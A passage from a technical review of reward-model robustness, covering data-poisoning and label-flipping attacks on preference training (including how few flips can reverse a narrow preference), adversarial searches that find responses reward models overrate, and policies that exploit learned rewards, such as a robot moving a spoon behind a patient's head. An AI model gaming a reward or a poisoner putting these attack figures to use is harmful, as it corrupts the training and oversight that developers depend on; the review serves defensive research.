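When H is much larger than d, this calculation replaces the 169 in the theorem with 0.64. With one poisoned point per 100 honest ones, the danger then begins at about 6,400 weights, well below the number at which the theorem guarantees it.

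The theorem does not cover most reward-learning data sets, because with 4,096 weights it requires about 214 million honest points. For smaller data sets, Hoang remarks that 728·√(H·ln d) poisoned points are enough, though the steps of the proof give a constant of about 1,030 instead of 728. With 33,000 honest points, either constant gives more poisoned points than honest ones, so the remark is of little use at that size. The direct calculation for the geometric median gives about 450 poisoned points.

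The theorem also shows only that training would stay at the target, not that it would reach the target from another starting point. For logistic regression with a clipped mean, the proof relies on the faulty step about single points. The result for the geometric median still holds, because the poisoned points only need zero gradients.

### Experiments and the case for fewer features

Hoang tested two other defences, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, on synthetic data with 5,000 honest points. The first takes the median of each gradient entry separately, and the second discards the most extreme values of each entry before averaging. The true weights decreased, with the j-th equal to 1/√j. The learner used only the first k features, and Hoang varied k.

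Adding features first reduced the error, then increased it until the trained model was worse than one with all weights set to zero. In linear regression with a trimmed mean, two poisoned points among 5,002 did serious harm. The coordinate-wise median was more robust, but less than 1% of poisoned data still damaged it badly, even with 1,000 features in logistic regression. The best number of features fell as the number of poisoned points rose.

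A second test used two sets of 60,000 training images each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). A fixed random layer turned each image into a list of features, and a linear classifier learned from these features using a trimmed mean. As the number of features grew, the validation error again fell and then rose, even though at most 1% of the data were poisoned.

These tests gave the adversary more power than a poisoned data set would. The simulated adversary inserted a new gradient at each step to push the learner in the wrong direction, rather than adding fixed training points. In the synthetic tests, this gradient was 1,000 times as long as the remaining error in the weights. In logistic regression, some of these gradients could not have come from any data point. Part of the damage in the linear test may also come from having nearly as many features as honest points.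 The data then hardly vary in some directions, so even a small bias in the gradient can cause a large error in the weights.

Hoang's remedy is dimension reduction: training on fewer features so that an adversary has fewer directions to exploit. This loses whatever the discarded features would have contributed. In the synthetic linear test, keeping the first 100 of 5,000 features discards 43% of the squared length of the true weights. That selection also relied on knowing which features mattered most, which a developer with an unlabelled hidden state usually does not know. Sparse estimation chooses features from the data, but poisoned data could distort that choice too.

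### What the theorem would need from a reward model

Hoang's result applies to a reward head only if the features stay fixed during training and their differences vary about equally in every direction. The adversary must also control both the responses that people compare and the choices, and the developers must be using a robust average. Each of these conditions is doubtful. Hidden states may vary mainly in a few directions, which lowers the effective dimension, and an adversary can only use feature vectors that some text produces. Standard training minimises the ordinary average loss, so the limit of 0.28 per point applies instead.

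Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally, and expects attacks on them to require more parameters than in the linear case. The paper's suggestion that models in highly adversarial settings should stay below billions of parameters is therefore based on an extrapolation.

Grouping the data by source may help. If a learner first averages the gradients from each annotator and then combines these averages robustly, H and P become numbers of annotators instead of comparisons. Each honest annotator's average also carries more information than a single comparison. Hoang conjectures that if every honest source supplies N data points, the attack requires about N times as many weights to work.

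### Flipped preference labels

An annotator who judges responses written by a model usually controls only the choices. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse an adversary who reverses some of them. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, for policies whose logits are linear in fixed features. Reversing a choice then changes the gradient of the loss by an amount that does not depend on the current weights, and the same is true for a linear reward. If θ is the reward's weights and z is the feature difference between the preferred and rejected responses, the gradient is −(1 − σ(θ·z))·z. Reversing the choice makes it σ(θ·z)·z, a change of z for any θ.

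At the adversary's target weights, the flips have to cancel the gradient of the clean data. Each flip contributes at most the length of the longest feature difference, so the number of flips is at least the length of the clean gradient divided by this maximum. Finding the smallest set of flips that works is computationally hard in general, and such a set may not exist.

The bound can be far too low in high dimension, because it assumes that every flip pushes exactly in the required direction. Suppose an adversary wants to reverse a reward with 4,096 weights that people follow 67% of the time. For isotropic features, the bound is only about 0.6% of the labels. Adding up how far each available flip pushes in the right direction shows that the adversary must flip at least 27%, a share that does not depend on d when there is much more data than weights. The gap reflects the same geometry as Hoang's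 theorem. Hoang also suggests that in high dimension, flipped labels do about √d times less harm than points the adversary fully controls.

Reversing one narrow preference can take far fewer corrupted labels. Suppose 66 of 33,000 comparisons concern a topic with its own weight, and people chose the better response in 55 of them. Flipping 44 of those 55 labels, or 0.13% of the data, reverses the split and the learned preference on that topic.

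*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) considers an adversary who adds comparisons instead. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the size of the original data set. This agrees with the calculation above for undefended logistic regression.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest label flips that produce a given reward. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different label changes lead to the same fitted weights, so an adversary can choose the one with the fewest flips. For fixed features, they derive upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of flips. They assume that the adversary can change the probability of each label continuously and that the learner has the exact average loss.

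They also prove that adding features never reduces the number of label flips needed to reach a given target reward, because each new feature adds another condition that the flips must satisfy. This is compatible with Hoang's finding that more features help the adversary, because Hoang's adversary can invent points that exploit each new direction, while theirs can only flip the labels of existing pairs. Dimension reduction may therefore protect against invented data while reducing the number of label flips needed to reach some rewards.

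Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer answers. They looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect and trained the whole model with DPO. The table shows how much longer the answers became on average, compared with training on clean labels.

| Data set and model | Original attack | Attack with fewer flips | Reduction in flips |
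|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20% |

As the theory predicts, the savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. The method saved nothing on a third data set, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. On HH-RLHF, however, the modified attack also had a weaker average effect, so part of the saving may come from a smaller change in the model. The estimates for the two Llama models under the original attack were also imprecise, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points.

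The lower bound on the cost falls when the features can change during training. In the worst case, the network could learn a single feature that matches the target reward, leaving the adversary only one condition to satisfy. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic, because real training may never find such a feature.

Work on defences has begun to use the same geometry. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) develops versions of DPO for data with at most K flipped labels. It bounds how far their training gradients can differ from those of ordinary DPO on clean data, whichever labels the adversary flips. It also tests these versions on three preference data sets, including cases where the defence's assumptions are wrong.

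## What tests of neural reward models show

In a neural reward model, only the reward head is linear. If rewriting a response changes its hidden state from h to h′, the score changes by exactly θ·(h′ − h). But the results for linear rewards don't predict how far the hidden state moves when the text changes, so experiments are needed to measure it.

### Removing a direction from the reward head

When a head rewards the wrong thing, engineers can edit it without retraining. HARVE does this with a few dozen examples. Liu and colleagues tested it on eight open reward models.

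They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. Of these, 784 pairs cover law, policy or compliance, and their flawed answers are about as long as the good ones. These flawed answers might cite invented court cases, omit part of a legal test or drop caveats such as "likely". The other pairs come from an existing benchmark. The reward models gave the good answer the higher score in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. But one model, the 3-billion-parameter GRM, did so in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer dropped its caveats.

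For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four kinds of professional flaw on which it did worst. From about 20 training pairs of each kind, they kept the "fooled" pairs, those in which the flawed answer scored higher. This left between 3 and 20 pairs. They subtracted the good answer's hidden state from the flawed answer's, averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1. For a single direction u, the edited weights are

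θ − α(θ·u)u

where α is the strength of the edit. With several directions, which may overlap, HARVE subtracts α times the part of θ that lies in the subspace they span.

The toy estimate (2.1, −1.2, 0.7) gives a score of 1.26 to response c, which is polite but mostly wrong, and 1.22 to response a, which is better. Subtracting a's features from c's gives (−0.5, −0.5, 0.7). With α = 1, the edit changes the weights to about (2.12, −1.18, 0.67), and both responses score 1.24. With α = 1.5, response a leads by 0.02.

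The edit multiplies the flawed answers' average lead in the fooled pairs by 1 − α, so removing a direction completely (α = 1) produces only a tie on average. Liu and colleagues chose strengths from 1.10 to 2.50. Because these are all above 1, the edited heads penalise what they used to reward.

The table shows how often the good answer scored higher, before and after the edit. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

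| Reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench (hard part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM, 3B | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
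| FsfairX, 8B | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork, 8B | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

The average gains are 24 percentage points on the targeted flaws, 1 point on other flaws and 5.3 points on RM-Bench. The paper's introduction gives 21.1 points for the targeted flaws and 2.4 for RM-Bench, which don't match its results for the individual models. Three models did slightly worse on the other flaws. The averages also include larger losses. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics questions fell from 36% to 29%, although its accuracy on chat questions rose from 32% to 64%. Almost half of the total gain on RM-Bench comes from RM-Mistral. RM-Bench was also not a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues took it into account when they chose α.

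Two of their interpretations go further than the evidence. In the first, they conclude that fooled pairs isolate the cause of the error better than the full set of training pairs does, because directions from fooled pairs line up better with the head θ (an average cosine of 0.24, compared with −0.05). But a fooled pair is by definition one whose difference has a positive dot product with θ, so the average of these differences must point partly along θ, whatever caused the errors.

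They also split each direction into a style part and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They infer that the parts interact, but accuracy can jump this way without any interaction, because a linear head adds the parts' contributions to the score. For example, if a flawed answer leads by 1.0, with 0.4 from style and 0.6 from the remainder, removing either part leaves it ahead, while removing both eliminates the lead.

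Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an edited head. The edit changes at most four directions out of thousands, so a policy could still find errors in the others.

### Irrelevant features and missing situations

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested what happens when a policy optimises a learned reward. They labelled comparisons using a known formula for the simulated robots' true reward. They then trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these labels, and trained a robot to maximise that learned reward. Each cell in the table gives the reward network's accuracy on new comparisons, then the trained robot's success rate.

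| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 94%, 4% | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0.3% | 93%, 1% | 97% |

More data helped a lot on the feeding task but barely helped on the other two. Dimension alone can't explain this, because the reward network for the reaching task had only 13 inputs.

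The true reward in that task depends on five of the inputs. The other eight, which include joint angles and speeds, are distractors. The robot performed much better when Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, and worse the more of them they left in. In the training data, higher speed went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The robot then folded its arm and spun far faster than in any training example. At such high speeds, the small error in that weight produced a large error in reward.

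Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its main problem was with a relevant feature, the spoon's signed distance to the mouth. In the training examples, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a distance close to zero. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

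Reward models that were highly accurate on comparisons similar to their training data could still produce these failures. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, a network with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data. They also used a second network to detect when the robot went outside the training data and penalised it for doing so, but the robot learned to exploit that network too and performed even worse.

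### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

These networks were small and had no pretraining. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models that serve as reward models also respond to irrelevant features. It applies 28 kinds of rewrite to response pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Some rewrites add quotation marks or spaces around punctuation, some paraphrase the text or introduce typing errors, and others target code, mathematics or safety. Most treat both responses the same way, so the better one should still score higher. The ten reward models tested had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

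Rewriting the test pairs lowered accuracy for all kinds of model, in many cases to below chance. Large models lost about as much accuracy as small ones. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the wrong one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

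Some rewrites are unfair tests of a reward model. Typing errors and deleted words can change the meaning, and one rewrite adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. But accuracy also fell under milder changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. For a linear reward, this penalty is proportional to (θ·z)², where z is the difference between the two feature vectors. It has the same effect as adding a comparison for which people report a reward difference of zero. Paraphrases therefore provide data about directions that the original comparisons may not have covered.

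| Type of pair | Original accuracy, standard → penalised | Accuracy after rewrites, standard → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the model less accurate on the original pairs but more accurate after rewrites in three of the four groups. Most of these rewrites were not paraphrases, so the benefit carried over to changes that training did not include. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to choose among 64 responses or to train a policy, another language model judged the penalised model's results better in up to 59% of cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same rewrites to test a different training method, CROME, on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

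### Responses found by searching for errors

Wu and colleagues wrote their rewrites without looking at any particular reward model, and expected a targeted search to do more damage. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, carried out such a search. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model with 8 billion parameters to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. If r₁ is the target's score and r₂ the other model's, the reward for the attacking model is

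r₁ − λr₂

as long as r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

The linear case shows why disagreement between reward models is useful. If two models estimate the true weights θ as θ + e₁ and θ + e₂, then with λ = 1 the true weights cancel and the attacking model maximises (e₁ − e₂)·x, where only the errors remain. A larger λ also favours responses that the second model scores low. The method cannot find errors that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

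The researchers attacked three of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the new response above an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, the researchers replaced words with synonyms and trained a policy on the attacked model's reward for much longer than usual.

| Target | Synonyms | Long training on the target | Adv-RM |
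|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The 27B model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. The human figures have standard errors of up to 6 points. The result for the 70B model also depends on the judge, because only 24% of the attacks on that model were successful when Llama 405B was the judge. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) extends the search to inputs that are not natural language, using a method that needs only the target model's scores.

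Adding about 1,000 of the discovered responses to the training data as examples of bad answers made the reward model more robust. In a test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, policy training with the more robust model improved on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as training with a standard reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took three times as much computation.

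Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts a response's quality. The correlation was −0.70 for responses from the attacking model and −0.05 for ordinary responses. A pessimistic penalty, such as the one Yu and colleagues base on unfamiliarity, may likewise be better at rejecting strange responses than at ranking ordinary ones.

### The evidence on size

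In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that larger reward models held up better when policies were trained against them. This is the strongest evidence against the simple rule that larger reward models should be easier to exploit because each extra weight is another possible source of error. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the comparisons from which the other reward models learned and to measure the true reward of policies trained on those models.

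For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in true reward with the formula

q · (A − B·log q)

where q is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and A and B depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at q = exp(A/B − 1), where it equals B·q. With A = 1, lowering B from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the largest gain from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can thus allow much more optimisation before the true reward starts to fall.

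Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons show a related effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length when they extrapolate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that size alone does not solve the problem, since the 20B model they tested scored below 3B and 8B models. But those models also differ in their training data and developers. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20B version chose the good answer in 80% of the pairs across the whole benchmark, against 70% for the 1.8B version, which agrees with the result of Gao and colleagues. The successful attacks on the 340B model don't contradict that result, because Gao and colleagues measured resistance to ordinary optimisation, which rarely produced a successful attack when Bukharin and colleagues tested it.

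A newer experiment concentrates on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, every response has its own independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M such rewards is on average at most about σ√(2·log 2M) above the mean. A limit K on the KL divergence also restricts the gain to σ√(2K). Together, these give a limit of about

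σ√(2 · min(K, log 2M))

Increasing the amount of data, M, from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 4.7σ to 5.2σ. In the experiments, the gains fitted √(log M) better than M or √M for all three sizes, and the fits explained 97% to 99% of the variation. These fits do not show whether larger reward models do better with the same data.

### Parameters and effective dimension

Larger reward models can do better because the number of parameters is a poor measure of how many quantities the data have to determine. A more useful measure for a linear head with a ridge penalty ρ is its effective dimension. If vⱼ is the variance of the feature differences in the j-th direction, this is the sum over all directions of

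vⱼ / (vⱼ + ρ)

A direction with a variance far above ρ counts almost fully toward the effective dimension, and one with a variance far below ρ hardly counts. If the variances fall as 1/j² and ρ is 0.0001, a head with 4,096 weights has an effective dimension of about 154. Doubling the weights to 8,192 raises it only to about 155. The part of the average error that comes from noise depends on the effective dimension, so it hardly changes either. For the same reason, one cannot simply substitute a network's parameter count for d in Hoang's threshold for poisoning.

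Pretraining may also put the features that matter into directions of high variance, which the head learns more fully. In the same example, the head learns about 99% of the true weight on the 10th direction but only 1% of the weight on the 1,000th. A larger language model can therefore yield a better reward model if its pretraining makes the features that reflect quality vary more. Gao and colleagues may have found that larger reward models did better because the larger networks started with better features.

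The evidence for this is indirect. Yao and colleagues' ℓ1 penalty improved accuracy while keeping fewer than 8% of a head's weights, and HARVE greatly changed the scores by editing a few directions. Neither result measures effective dimension. Gao and colleagues changed the features and the number of weights together, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A low effective dimension also offers little protection against deliberately chosen inputs. If the true reward depends on the 1,000th direction, a model that ignores this direction has almost the same average error, because ordinary responses hardly vary along it. But someone can write a response that does differ along it, and the model's score will hardly change even though the true reward does. The high scores for text without punctuation may have arisen this way, since ordinary responses nearly always have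 punctuation.

### Harmless noise and chosen inputs

A reward model can fit the noise in its data exactly and still be accurate on average, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Suppose a linear reward model learns from 10,000 scores with noise of standard deviation 1. A few strong features with variance 1 determine the reward, and a million weak features, each with variance 0.0001, are unrelated to it. The minimum-norm solution fits every score exactly.

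The weak part of each response has a squared length of about 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. By the earlier calculation for the minimum-norm solution, the weights on the weak features must then have a squared length of about 10,000/100 = 100 to fit all the noise. These weights cause only a small error on a new response, about √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, and the weak features shrink the weights on the strong ones by only about 1%.

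The error is much larger for a response whose weak part has the usual length of 10 but points in the same direction as the weights on the weak features. Those weights also have a length of 10, so the error is 10 × 10 = 100, a thousand times the typical error. Random sampling would not find such a response, since the largest error among a million random responses is only about 0.5. With D weak features, n scores and noise σ, the typical error is σ√(n/D), which shrinks as weak features are added, but the largest error for a response of normal length stays at σ√n.

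A large reward model can therefore withstand ordinary optimisation and still be vulnerable to a deliberate search. In a real network, however, the search can only use hidden states that some text produces.

The experiment by Tien and colleagues comes closest to testing this difference between average and chosen inputs. They compared a reward network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, with one that had three layers of 256 units and about ten times as many weights. On the training situations, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward, with an EPIC distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233 for the smaller one. On the situations that the robots reached during reinforcement learning, the larger network was further away, at 0.707 compared with 0.598. This fits the theory, but the experiment compared only one pair of small networks without pretraining, and it doesn't show that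 fitted noise caused the difference. With 52,326 comparisons as training data, increasing the size of the network steadily improved the feeding robot's performance.

Bukharin and colleagues show that a reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still make severe errors on responses found by an attack, but their results point to a cause other than fitted noise. If fitted noise were the main problem, each retrained reward model should have new errors in many directions. Yet their attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining on the responses it had found. It may have exploited only a few gaps in the training data, which about 1,000 examples per round could fill. Many errors may instead have remained that the attacking model was too weak to find.
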